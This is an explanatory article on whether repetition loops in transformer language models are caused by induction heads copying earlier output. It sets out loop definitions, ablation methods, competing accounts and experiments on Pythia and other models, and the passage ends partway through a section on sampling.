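# Are repetition loops in language models caused by induction heads copying earlier output?

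## Loops, induction heads and the competing explanations

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. To generate text, it predicts one small piece, appends it, and predicts the next piece from all the text so far, including its own output. A repetition loop is a failure in which the model gets stuck repeating the same words. Loops occur in summarisation, dialogue and translation, and in models of many sizes.

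One explanation is that loops come from induction heads, model components that find an earlier match for the current text and make whatever followed it more probable. This improves prediction in documents where names and phrases recur, but it could turn one accidental repeat in the model's own output into an endless loop. Other researchers trace loops to components that respond specifically to repetition, or regard them as the model's default behavior when it finds nothing informative to use.

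### What counts as a loop

Models read and produce tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, define a loop as a token sequence $w_1, w_2, \dots$ for which there is a position $T$ and a length $n$ such that

$$w_t = w_{t+n} \quad \text{for all } t \ge T.$$

The text can be anything before $T$, but from $T$ on it repeats every $n$ tokens. In one loop from Mahaut and Franzon's experiments, the model repeats the sentence "The ruthenium complexes are more efficient catalysts than the iridium complexes" over and over. A model that keeps rephrasing one idea is repetitive but does not loop under this definition. Because real output is finite, the condition "for all $t$" cannot be checked in practice. Mahaut and Franzon instead let their models generate up to 300 tokens and kept cycles of more than one token that recurred at least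 twice.

By that test, loops are very common in Pythia, the openly available family of models the two researchers used. They cut 16,000 human-written sentences to the first 50 characters and had a version of Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters continue them. About 82% of the continuations fell into repetition. These are natural loops, which arise after ordinary text. For comparison, the researchers also made prompted loops by placing each repeating sequence twice in a new prompt, and the model carried on repeating every time.

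The 82% figure depends heavily on how each token is chosen from the model's predictions. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and Mahaut and Franzon used it because it is known to produce loops. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Top-p sampling, a common variant, draws only from the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold $p$. The figure therefore describes fairly small models under the decoding rule most prone to looping, and would be a poor estimate for a current chat assistant.

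### The parts of a transformer

Pythia is a transformer, the dominant design for language models and the one in which researchers discovered induction heads. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describe its parts in a way that suits the question of loops. For each token position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Layer by layer, components read this vector and add something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $\ell$ computes

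$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}.$$

Since everything is a sum, a researcher can ask what one component contributed, or take its contribution away.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position up to and including that one, which produces attention weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to take a weighted sum of another set of vectors, the values, and writes the result into the residual stream at the current position. Queries and keys determine where the head reads and values determine what it writes, so a head can read from the right position for a task without writing the right output.

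Each feed-forward neuron computes a weighted sum of the residual stream at one position and adds a fixed direction back in there, scaled by how strongly it activates. It can't read other positions directly, so a neuron that becomes active when text repeats must get its information about the earlier text from attention heads, though not necessarily from induction heads.

The model converts the final residual vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. Raising one token's logit makes that token more probable and all others less probable.

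### The induction circuit, step by step

Let letters stand for tokens, and suppose the text so far is

a b c d e c d e

with the last e in position 8. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, divide what happens next into three steps.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head writes into each position which token came just before it. Position 6, the second c, now carries the mark "preceded by e".
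2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, e, with these marks. The mark at position 6 fits, so the head attends to position 6. This is prefix matching. The head attends to the token after the earlier e and not to the earlier e itself.
3. The head passes on the identity of the token it found there, c, and so raises the logit of c.

If the model picks c, the text becomes a b c d e c d e c. The current token is c, and the two positions marked "preceded by c" (4 and 7) both hold d. The model produces d, then e, then c again. By the definition, $T = 3$ and $n = 3$. Each further cycle adds another matching position, and nothing in the circuit itself stops the process.

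In the same example, the circuit cannot have produced the second c, in position 6, which starts the loop. When the text read a b c d e, the letter e was new, so no mark matched it and the induction head had nothing to copy. Something else made c the next token. After that, an idealised model with only this circuit would loop for ever.

Real models contain many other components, and most recurring tokens don't lead to a loop. Words like "the" or "New" can be followed by many different words even within one text, as *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, so a match on one token is often a weak guide to what comes next. Many induction heads match on more than one token. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this in two-layer models by replacing an induction head's attention with a hand-written rule. A rule that matched one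 preceding token and defaulted to the first token of the text recovered about 65% of what the head contributed to prediction. Adding matches on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%.

Induction heads can also be built in different ways. There is evidence that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, uses a second method, in which the earlier head retrieves the position of the previous occurrence and the induction head shifts it forward by one. Researchers therefore identify induction heads by what they do rather than how they are built.

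### Scoring a head

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition. An induction head must show both prefix matching and copying on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Copying means that the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. Random tokens rule out the possibility that the head attends to a word merely because it would fit well next, as it might in ordinary prose.

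Şahin and colleagues give the prefix-matching score as a formula. Take $s$ random tokens and write them twice. If $A_{i,j}$ is the attention that a head pays from position $i$ to position $j$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}.$$

Position $s+i$ holds the same token as position $i$, so the token that followed it earlier is at position $i+1$. A head that always puts all its attention there scores 1. Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 tokens four times, while Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, repeated 50 tokens four times and averaged over five draws.

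The score is continuous, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts every head above 0.3. Doan and colleagues rank the heads and, in one experiment, take the top 3%, which is 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Two studies that both "remove the induction heads" may therefore remove rather different sets.

Attention weights show only where a head reads, so copying has to be measured separately. Olsson and colleagues converted each head's output directly into logits and computed how much of the total increase went to the attended token, which gave a copying score from −1 to 1. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found one head that copied text literally, with a prefix-matching score of 0.75 and a copying score of 0.89, and another that helped with translation, with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20. They suspected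 that later layers process the second head's output further. During a loop, both heads could show the attention pattern typical of induction heads, but only the first would clearly be raising the logit of the next token in the cycle.

Many later studies nevertheless identify induction heads by prefix matching alone. Doan and colleagues justify this by citing Bansal and others, who found copying ability spread over nearly all heads, so a high copying score does little to distinguish induction heads. That is a fair reason to select heads by their attention, but the heads these studies call "induction heads" have only been shown to match prefixes, which is half of the original definition.

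The number of induction heads also does not measure how well a model copies. *Copy-Paste Language Models* describes models with a separate output component for copying. These models copied random sequences better than ordinary models of the same size, though they had 4 induction heads and the ordinary models had 13 to 15.

### Where the idea came from

Olsson and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied in-context learning rather than loops. In-context learning is a model's use of examples or patterns in its prompt without any change to its weights. They measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and followed 34 transformers through training.

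In models with more than one layer, this advantage rose abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error). Heads with high prefix-matching scores formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change, as expected, since the circuit needs one head to use the output of another in an earlier layer. When the researchers altered the architecture so that a single layer could match prefixes, one-layer models improved too.

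After the abrupt change, a model was much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a recurring phrase in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. It was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This bears directly on loops, since the model's tendency to repeat the earlier continuation made the correct new word less likely.

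The causal evidence covers only small models. In those with only attention layers, removing induction heads eliminated almost all of the measured in-context learning. The team did not run this test on its full-scale models and rated the evidence there as mainly correlational. Şahin and colleagues have since weakened the broader claim about in-context learning by showing that models trained with less incentive to copy still learned tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. The narrower finding, that ordinary transformers with two or more layers develop heads that continue repeated sequences, has held up well and is the one that matters for loops.

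### Switching components off

Finding such heads active during a loop would not establish that they cause it. For that, researchers intervene. The general method is activation patching: run the model, replace the output of a chosen set of components $S$ with some other value, and let the rest of the computation proceed. The effect of $S$ on an input $x$ is

$$M(\text{normal run on } x) - M(\text{run on } x \text{ with } S \text{ replaced}),$$

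where $M$ is any number read off the output. For a loop, $M$ could be the logit of the token that continues the cycle minus the logit of its nearest rival.

The result of an ablation can depend on what replaces the component's output. The simplest method, zero ablation, sets the output to zero. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that later layers have adapted to the component's usual output, so zero may be as abnormal an input for them as a very large value. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over some set of texts. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), this removes the information that varies across those texts and keeps what is constant. The choice of texts therefore matters. If the average for a neuron that responds to repetition came from looping text, the neuron would stay active throughout the experiment.

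A third option is to take the replacement activations from a run on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), by Heimersheim and Nanda, generally recommends this over ablation because it tends to keep the model closer to its normal state. Inserting activations from an altered prompt into a normal run shows which activations are necessary for the behaviour, while inserting normal activations into the altered run shows which are sufficient to restore it.

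These experiments are hard to interpret for loops because the interventions can damage the model in other ways. When Doan and colleagues removed an increasing number of induction heads from Llama-3.1-8B, they saw broken output. Gibberish is not periodic, so counting loops alone would make this damage look like a cure. Damage can also cause repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024), by Hiraoka and Inui, reports that forcing randomly chosen neurons to activate made many texts repetitive, and suggests unstable internal states as one reason.

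Ablation studies therefore need a random-component control, in which researchers ablate an equal number of randomly chosen components and count only the difference between the two effects. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* gives a clean example from a task of predicting synthetic token sequences. Zeroing all induction heads reduced the accuracy of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance, and made a 3-billion-parameter model much less accurate. Zeroing the same number of other heads reduced accuracy little or not at all. The task involved no loops, but an ablation study of loops needs the same comparison, along with some check that the model still produces sensible text.

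A negative result is also hard to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues point out, many behaviours rely on several redundant pathways. If loops continue after an ablation, the ablated heads may never have contributed to them, or other heads may have taken over their function.

### Three accounts

The copying account holds that loops occur when induction circuits copy the model's own earlier output. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes a developed version of this account to Wang and others under the name "induction head toxicity". In this version, induction heads come to dominate the logits, outweighing the contributions of other heads. The account is appealing because it needs no new mechanism, since models already have induction circuits and those circuits continue repeated sequences. But the same circuits are present when a model generates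 text that does not loop, so the account still has to explain when copying dominates.

According to the dedicated-component account, particular parts of the network drive loops. The main candidates are repetition neurons, which are feed-forward neurons that become more active once text begins to repeat. Other candidates are sparse-autoencoder features, which are directions in a model's activations identified by a separately trained network. Each feature tends to represent one recognisable property. Hiraoka and Inui found that activating repetition neurons produced repetition more often than activating random neurons.

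These two accounts overlap. A feed-forward neuron receives input only from its own position, so it depends on attention heads for the information that the text is repeating. Doan and colleagues propose that induction heads supply this information and that the neurons enforce the repetition later in the network. If they are right, the two accounts describe parts of the same mechanism, and switching off either the heads or the neurons should weaken the loop. The dedicated-component account differs from the induction-head account only where the neurons sustain a loop without any help from induction heads.

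On the fallback account, models resort to repetition when they are unsure of the next token, for instance when a question exceeds their knowledge, and smaller and less trained models do so more. Mahaut and Franzon credit this idea to *From Loops to Oops* (2024), by Ivgi and others. The idea alone is compatible with the copying account, because a model short of other information could fall back on its induction heads. Uncertainty would then explain when loops occur, and copying would explain how they are produced. The survey describes a stronger version that does compete with the copying account. In this version, a kind of repetition appears very early in training and uses no dedicated circuit, while attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks.

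Other work looks for the cause in repetitive training text. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) compares this explanation with those based on copying circuits and finds that nobody has yet decided between them on a broad set of independently trained models. Both could be right, since repetition in the training data also affects whether induction heads form. Training data could explain why a network tends to repeat, while the three accounts above concern the mechanism that produces the repetition.

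The accounts lead to different expectations:

| | Attention during a loop | Induction heads disabled | Repetition neurons disabled | Models that never learned to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Copying** | Falls on the token after the earlier match, and raises its logit | Loops stop or become rarer; disabling random heads does much less | Little change, unless the neurons pass on the heads' signal | Few loops |
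| **Dedicated components** | No particular pattern required | Loops continue if other heads can activate the neurons | Loops stop or become rarer; disabling random neurons does much less | Loops, if the neurons form without copying |
| **Fallback (strong version)** | Diffuse, or fixed on uninformative tokens | Loops continue, perhaps more often | No specific effect | Loops, perhaps more often |

The last column describes an ideal case. Şahin and colleagues came close to it when they left out of training every token a model could have predicted from an earlier matching pair. Their models still copied to some extent.

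### Onset and persistence

Each cell of the table contains two predictions, one about how a loop starts and one about how it continues. An account may be right about one and wrong about the other. In the lettered example, the induction circuit accounted for everything after the second c and nothing before it. A model might first repeat a phrase out of uncertainty, without copying, and so create the context that lets induction heads sustain the loop. Induction heads could also start a loop by copying an old phrase, after which neurons or habits learned in training sustain it. It is well established that the probability of a repeated sequence tends to rise with each cycle, but this concerns how loops continue and doesn't show what caused the first repeat.

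A prompted loop begins with repeated text already in place, so experiments on it can test only why a loop continues. A natural loop shows both how the loop begins and how it continues, and these need to be measured separately. Mahaut and Franzon do this by numbering the cycles and tracking the model from the first one onwards. By the third cycle, the context of a natural loop contains two identical sequences, as their prompted condition does from the start. If disabling induction heads only from that point on breaks the loop, the heads were sustaining it, but they may have had no part in starting it.

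## Theory and behaviour: how loops can form with and without copying

Once a sentence appears in the context, a language model becomes more likely to repeat it, and each further copy tends to raise that probability more. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Learning to Break the Loop* and called it the self-reinforcement effect. They trained a 750-million-parameter transformer on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. Then they fed it one sentence repeated 100 times and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. They did this for 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words.

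In all three sets, one earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. For instance, "oranges" is more probable after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off, and so did the share of tokens that greedy decoding would have chosen. Probability rose faster for real sentences than for random strings. When the researchers split the Wikipedia sentences into five groups by starting probability, the groups that started higher also ended higher. Greedy decoding builds sentences from probable tokens, so it tends to produce the kind whose probability rises most with repetition.

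These loops were prompted, so the experiment is about how loops persist. Xu and colleagues avoided natural loops because models don't always fall into them, and because stray tokens and small changes between copies make them hard to score. They did plot one natural loop, about a crater on the Moon, in which the probability of the word "located" rose in the same way.

### One shared token is enough

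Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, took the experiment to larger models. In LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, repeating the sentence "Answer is A" moved the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.0. Ten copies had a strong effect in all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 125 million to 65 billion parameters. Even random strings ended up with probabilities near one, which they had not done in the earlier study. Yan and colleagues suggest that model size and the amount of training data explain the difference. (They put the earlier model at 150 million parameters, though Xu's paper gives 750 million.)

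To find the smallest pattern that has this effect, they made 20 copies of each random string, keeping a few tokens fixed and replacing the rest with new random tokens in each copy. A single shared token was enough to make that token more probable. When two shared tokens were adjacent, the average probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several copies. With other tokens between them, it rose only to about 0.2, and the size of the gap made little difference.

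An induction head could produce the result for adjacent tokens, since the first token's earlier occurrence is followed by the second. The basic circuit explains the result for separated tokens less well, because the token just before the target is random and different in every copy, so there is usually no earlier match to copy from. A head that attends a fixed distance back could still find the right token, because all copies had the same length, but that isn't prefix matching. Self-reinforcement therefore seems to involve more than the one-token induction circuit.

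Yan and colleagues also blocked every token in LLaMA-65B from attending to the token directly before it. Reinforcement of adjacent pairs fell to about a tenth. This is consistent with induction heads causing the reinforcement, because the induction circuit begins with a previous-token head. But the block also removes everything else the model does by attending to the preceding token.

The effect also appears in speech models. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested two models that can listen and talk at the same time. The more often the researchers inserted the word "purple", the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds. In one of the two models, the word that dominated a loop had been growing more frequent before the loop began. Such evidence about how loops start is rare, but the researchers picked the word after the loop occurred, so some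 of the rise may come from the selection.

### A worked feedback model

A small invented model shows how a modest gain per copy can produce a loop. Suppose a token starts with probability $p_0 = 0.01$, and each earlier occurrence in the same setting adds 2 to its logit while the rivals' logits stay where they are. Adding 2 multiplies the token's odds by $e^2$, or about 7.4. After $n$ earlier occurrences its probability is

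$$p_n = \frac{p_0\,e^{2n}}{1-p_0+p_0\,e^{2n}}.$$

A loop continues only if the model keeps producing every token in the cycle. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) uses the fact that the chance of completing another cycle is the product of the token probabilities along it. If each token in a ten-token cycle has probability $p_n$, like the token above, and the decoder samples directly from the model's probabilities, that chance is $p_n^{10}$.

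| Earlier occurrences | Probability of one token | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | about 3 in a trillion |
| 2 | 0.36 | about 3 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.97 | 72% |
| 5 | 0.996 | 96% |

It takes two or three copies for another cycle to go from very unlikely to likely. The chance of completing each further cycle then approaches 1 so quickly that a text with four copies has about a 68% chance of never leaving the loop, if the context can grow without limit. These chances depend heavily on the tokens' starting probability. If it is 0.5 instead of 0.01, the chance of completing another cycle is already 28% after one copy and 83% after two.

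Greedy decoding needs less than this to stay in the loop. The loop token only has to be the most likely token at every position. A token with a probability of 0.80 always is, and one with a probability of 0.36 may be. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 also can't leave the loop once every loop token has a probability of at least 0.9, because each is then the only token that can be sampled at its position.

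In real models, each copy eventually adds much less than the invented model's 2 logits. Chen and Wang repeated sentences up to 200 times in eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The log-odds of a typical token rose steeply over the first few copies and then slowly, reaching between 6 and 18 after 200 copies. The invented model roughly matches the early rise but gives a far higher value after 200 copies, about 395. At that point, under plain sampling, the median chance of escaping the loop during the next copy was about 10% in Llama-3.2-3B and 0.016% in Qwen3-8B.

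### Loops without any copying

A decoder can loop without any ability to copy. For example, a greedy decoder that uses only the last token always follows a given token with the same next token. Because the vocabulary is finite, the decoder must eventually repeat a token. It then writes the same tokens that followed the first occurrence, and it cycles from there on.

This can happen quickly. Suppose each token's successor is a random draw from $n$ tokens. The chance that the first $k$ tokens are all different is about $e^{-k^2/2n}$, and adding this up over all $k$ gives an expected first repeat after about

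$$\sqrt{\pi n/2}$$

steps. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that is about 280.

Language differs from a random map in that many words share the same likely successor. If one word were the most probable successor of a tenth of the vocabulary, and the map were otherwise random, the decoder would reach that word for the second time after about 20 steps, closing the loop.

Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, built a theory on such words, which they call high-inflow words. They begin with a Markov chain, a process in which the next word depends only on the current one. Let $B_{ij}$ be the probability that word $j$ follows word $i$, leaving out the marker that ends a text, and let $m$ be the average number of possible successors per word. Their "average repetition probability" is

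$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})}{m^k}.$$

The trace, $\operatorname{tr}(B^{2k})$, is the sum, over all words, of the probability of being back at the starting word after $2k$ steps, which includes going round a loop of $k$ words twice. Dividing by $m^k$ adjusts for the number of paths a text could take. Under greedy decoding every word has one successor, so $m = 1$, the division does not shrink the later terms, and the sum can diverge. Sampling spreads the probability over more successors, which lowers $R$.

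Fu and colleagues then derive an upper bound on $R$ that rises with a word's inflow. They conclude that high-inflow words, rather than merely frequent ones, lead to repetition, and that the cause lies in language itself. Their inference from the bound is weak, because a higher upper bound on $R$ doesn't mean that $R$ is higher.

Their experiments support the idea better. They merged high-inflow pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens and trained translation models on the result. The share of output inside repeated snippets fell from 5.1% to 4.2% with almost no loss of translation quality, and more aggressive merging cut it further with some loss of quality. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, however, the tokens on which greedy two-token maps ended up had higher inflow than equally frequent tokens in only 1 of 13 models.

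The extension to real language models is more doubtful. Fu and colleagues treat each step of a real model as the same one-word chain plus small random disturbances that average out to zero. But self-reinforcement pushes towards what the text already contains and can raise a probability from 0.03 to almost 1, so it is neither small nor random. Xu and colleagues reject the one-word approximation for much the same reason.

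The one-token decoder assigns the same probabilities on each pass through the loop because it conditions only on the last token. In the measured models, the probabilities rise from one copy to the next, so real models clearly respond to the earlier copies while the loop runs. A short effective memory might still start a loop.

### Why finiteness explains little in a real model

A full language model also has a finite vocabulary and context window, so under greedy decoding it must end in a cycle. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model with a vocabulary of $T$ tokens and a window of $K$ tokens is a Markov chain with about $T^K$ states, where each state is the entire text in the window. The paper puts the number of possible transitions for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, at about $10^{9632}$.

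If that chain behaved like a random map, the first repeat would come after roughly $10^{4800}$ tokens. Most of the chain's states are gibberish, but *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) counts only plausible continuations and still gets a number that grows exponentially with the window.

A more basic problem is that the finiteness argument doesn't apply until the context window is full. Before then, each state is longer than the last, so no state can occur twice. In a model with a window of 2,048 tokens, a loop that starts within the first 300 tokens does so long before the window is full.

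So if a model with a long window loops early, different contexts must be leading it to the same next token. It may effectively be using only the last few tokens, or it may be copying. It is uncertain how far behaviour seen with short windows carries over to long ones. In *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) ran six models with greedy decoding from 96 random starts, limiting how many tokens they could read. With two tokens visible, between 22% and 70% of starts ended in one token repeated forever. With 16 visible, this no longer happened in four of the six models. The measure doesn't count cycles longer than one token, which may well have still occurred.

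### Is the copying "overgeneralized"?

Describing loops as overgeneralized copying implies that the model has learned a sound rule and applies it too widely. Xu and colleagues lean toward this view. Only 0.02% of sentences in Wikitext-103 repeat the sentence before them, yet one repetition is enough to raise the probability that their model repeats the sentence again. They suspect that it has learned a shortcut of copying whatever followed the same words earlier.

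Yan and colleagues show why training would teach such a shortcut. In 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the more often a word had occurred in a passage, the more likely it was to occur again. They also trained three small models to continue text from a prompt: one with the full prompt, one with the tokens that would recur later removed, and one with an equal number of random tokens removed. The model without the recurring tokens ended with the worst predictions. Copying therefore helps a model predict human text, but it could go wrong when the repeats come from the model itself.

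The opposing argument is that a model is right to assign a high probability to a fourth copy of a sentence after three. Exact repeats are rare overall, but three in a row strongly suggest a chorus, a log file or some other text that goes on repeating. An invented example shows that this is compatible with the 0.02% figure. Suppose that in one document in 10,000, each sentence has a 90% chance of repeating the one before, and that in all other documents the chance is 0.01%. About 0.02% of all sentences are then repeats, but the chance of another repeat is 43% after two identical sentences and 90% after three.

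A model that predicts 90% here has not overgeneralized. The prediction is wrong only when the decoder produced the copies, because they are then no longer evidence of what kind of document this is. If loops form this way, the problem is feeding the model's output back to it as input.

The choice of decoder matters. Greedy decoding can produce a sentence to which the model assigns a very low probability. For example, if each of 20 tokens has probability 0.5, the whole sequence has a chance of about one in a million, but greedy decoding produces it every time. In Xu and colleagues' ordinary model, 44% of four-word sequences in greedy output were duplicates. With top-p sampling, the same model produced 1.4%, close to the 1.1% in human text, so nearly all of its excess repetition came from the way the decoder chose tokens.

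Decoding can't fully explain loops in newer models. Chen and Wang had two of them write structured output, such as tables and lists, by sampling from the unaltered probabilities. Sampled this way, a perfect predictor would loop no more often than human text does. Llama-3.1-8B never looped to the 3,000-token limit in 360 attempts, but Qwen3-4B did so 24 times (nearly 7%). This suggests that Qwen3-4B's predictions are faulty, at least on text it has written itself. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on models that transcribe documents, also argues that repetition is not solely a decoding failure.

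Loops are also most common where correct output is repetitive. With each developer's recommended sampling settings, 21% of structured outputs from Qwen3-4B and 16% from Llama-3.1-8B contained a loop, compared with 0% and 7% of their prose. Users often want a model to copy text. When Chen and Wang asked the two models to repeat a text word for word, they succeeded in more than 90% of cases. A sampler that penalises repeated sequences reduced the success rate to about 10%.

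"Overgeneralized" seems fair if it means only that a habit learned from human text carries over to the model's own output, where it is less reliable. These experiments don't test whether models overrate repetition in human text. Testing that would require comparing the probability a model gives to a fourth copy with how often a fourth copy follows three in its training data. Yan and colleagues counted how often single words recur, and single words recur much more often than whole sentences do.

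### What behaviour cannot distinguish

Rising probabilities show that a model uses the earlier copies, but several mechanisms would produce the same rise. Induction heads or repetition neurons could cause it. The model could also recognise a repetitive kind of document and adjust its predictions through many components at once. The 2 logits in the invented model could come from any of these mechanisms, or from several together.

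The size of the effect also doesn't help much in telling whether induction heads are responsible. In the invented model, probable sentences reinforce faster because they start closer to the top, whatever supplies the extra logits. Two models could assign identical probabilities at every step and produce indistinguishable loops, even if only one of them used induction heads to copy.

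## What attention heads do while a model loops

Telling these mechanisms apart requires looking inside a model while it loops. Mahaut and Franzon made Pythia write the same loop after two kinds of prompt and compared what its attention heads contributed each time. The head-by-head measurements and the sampling test come from the first version of their paper, released in April 2025. The findings about training, and about which tokens receive attention, come from the revised version, released that November.

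### One loop, two prompts

Pythia-1.4B looped after 82% of the sentence openings, and these openings became the natural prompts. If the model wrote ordinary text before looping, the researchers added that text to the prompt, so every natural prompt ended where its loop began. The prompted condition contained only the repeating sequence, written twice, and led to the same loop as the natural prompt.

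Each sequence appears in both conditions, so its wording cannot explain a difference between them, even though a list of download links may be easier to continue than a sentence about catalysts.

However, the paired conditions also differ in what comes before the sequence. The model generated the sequence by greedy decoding after the natural prompt, so every token was its top choice there from the start. In the prompted condition, the same sequence appears without the text that led to it and may begin mid-sentence.

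The researchers repeated the study on a smaller scale, with 1,000 openings, in two other Pythia models. The 70-million-parameter model looped after 98.9% of openings, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model after 83.1%. They take this as evidence that smaller models loop more, although going from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters made no difference. Loops averaged about 25 tokens in the two larger models, while the smallest model tended to produce very short ones.

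### Probability and entropy

For each of the first ten cycles, Mahaut and Franzon averaged the probability of the tokens and the entropy of the model's predictions. Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads over the vocabulary:

$$H = -\sum_w P(w)\log P(w).$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability, and largest when all tokens are equally likely.

In natural loops, probability was high and entropy low from the earliest cycles. In prompted loops, probability started much lower and rose steeply, and entropy fell sharply after the second cycle. Both kinds of loop ended with high probability and low entropy. The rise in probability and the fall in entropy were steepest in the largest model.

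The researchers take the different starting points as a sign that the model processes the two prompts differently. The design alone would produce at least part of this gap, because it selects natural loops that the model already prefers as continuations, then presents the same words out of context. The curves are more informative about how natural loops start. The model already gave the sequence a high probability when there was little or nothing to copy, so something other than copying made those tokens likely.

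High probability at the start of a loop also complicates the fallback account, which says that models repeat when they are unsure. The account could still be right, because a model can lack the knowledge a text requires and yet assign high probability to one next word. But then low entropy would not be evidence against the account, and high entropy would be only weak evidence for it.

### Which heads support the loop

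To estimate what each head contributed, the researchers translated its output into a prediction of its own. They adapted a method called the tuned lens, which trains a simple mathematical map from a component's output to a set of token probabilities. The training target was the full model's prediction on 10,000 ordinary texts. For each head $h$, they then compared $c$, the token that continues the cycle, with $r$, the most likely token that would break it. The measure was presumably

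$$\text{contrast}_h = P_h(c) - P_h(r),$$

where $P_h$ is the head's translated prediction. (The formula printed in the paper can only give positive numbers, but the paper reports negative ones and describes a comparison of probabilities.) A positive contrast means that the head pushes towards staying in the loop, and a negative one that it pushes towards leaving.

Four of the nearly 400 heads in Pythia-1.4B stood out. The label L4H4 means head 4 in layer 4.

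| Head | Natural loop | Prompted loop |
|---|---|---|
| L4H4 | Jumps at cycle 2, then fades | Strong throughout, reaching 0.15 |
| L9H9 | Jumps at cycle 2, still close to 0.15 at cycle 8 | Falls after cycle 2, below 0 by cycle 8 |
| L8H12 | Settles around 0.15 | Negative |
| L10H2 | Never above 0.05 | About 0.15 |

L4H4 and L9H9 support the loop in both conditions, but in natural loops they start doing so late. Their contrast changed little with one copy of the sequence in the context and jumped with two. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that once a natural loop has repeated a couple of times, the repetitive context triggers the same copying behaviour as their prompts.

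If L4H4 and L9H9 are induction heads, the basic circuit predicts a jump at two copies. The researchers used the last token of a sequence to represent the whole sequence and, as in the lettered example, that token has an earlier match only once the sequence has appeared twice. But the model had already returned to the start of the cycle once before then, when an induction head had nothing to copy and these two heads contributed little. The timing therefore suggests that something else started the loop and L4H4 and L9H9 joined it later.

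The researchers selected these heads by their contrast and reported no prefix-matching scores for them, so only the timing suggests that they are induction heads. Neither head steadily supports both natural and prompted loops. L4H4's contribution fades in natural loops while the next-token probability stays high, and L9H9 eventually counteracts prompted loops slightly.

The remaining heads also differed between conditions. In natural loops, nearly all of them pushed slightly towards the next token of the cycle, and none pushed clearly against it. In prompted loops, most had contrasts close to zero, and a few pushed against the next token, with contrasts as low as −0.18. These opposing heads grew in number and strength with each cycle. The researchers conclude that many heads contribute to natural loops, while prompted loops depend on a few.

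That conclusion depends heavily on the translation step. The map is trained to reproduce the full model's prediction, so it can use anything in a head's output that correlates with the next token, whether or not later layers use it. Information about which words usually follow others shouldn't matter much, because the loops contain the same words in both conditions. But information about the natural prompt's topic could matter, because a head that only carried the topic would appear to support any loop that fit it. Many heads carry such information, so many would appear to contribute.

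L8H12 is harder to explain. By the eighth cycle of a typical loop, the contexts in both conditions hold about 200 tokens of repeated text and differ mainly in their original openings. Yet the head pushes towards the loop in one condition and against it in the other. If it simply copied what followed the last match, it should have much the same effect in both.

Model size seems to matter too. The 70-million-parameter model relied on the same two heads in both conditions, and their contribution jumped at cycle 2. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, several heads again opposed the prompted loop, and natural loops showed hints of the diffuse pattern. The researchers trust this last result less because they ran the model at reduced numerical precision, and they followed it for only six cycles.

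### How the loops respond to sampling

Mahaut and Franzon also tested whether top-p sampling broke the two kinds of loop equally well. They varied $p$ and the number of copies already in the context, then measured how many outputs still contained a repetition and how closely the repeated text matched the greedy loop. They counted a single repeat as a repetition, a looser criterion than their definition of a loop.

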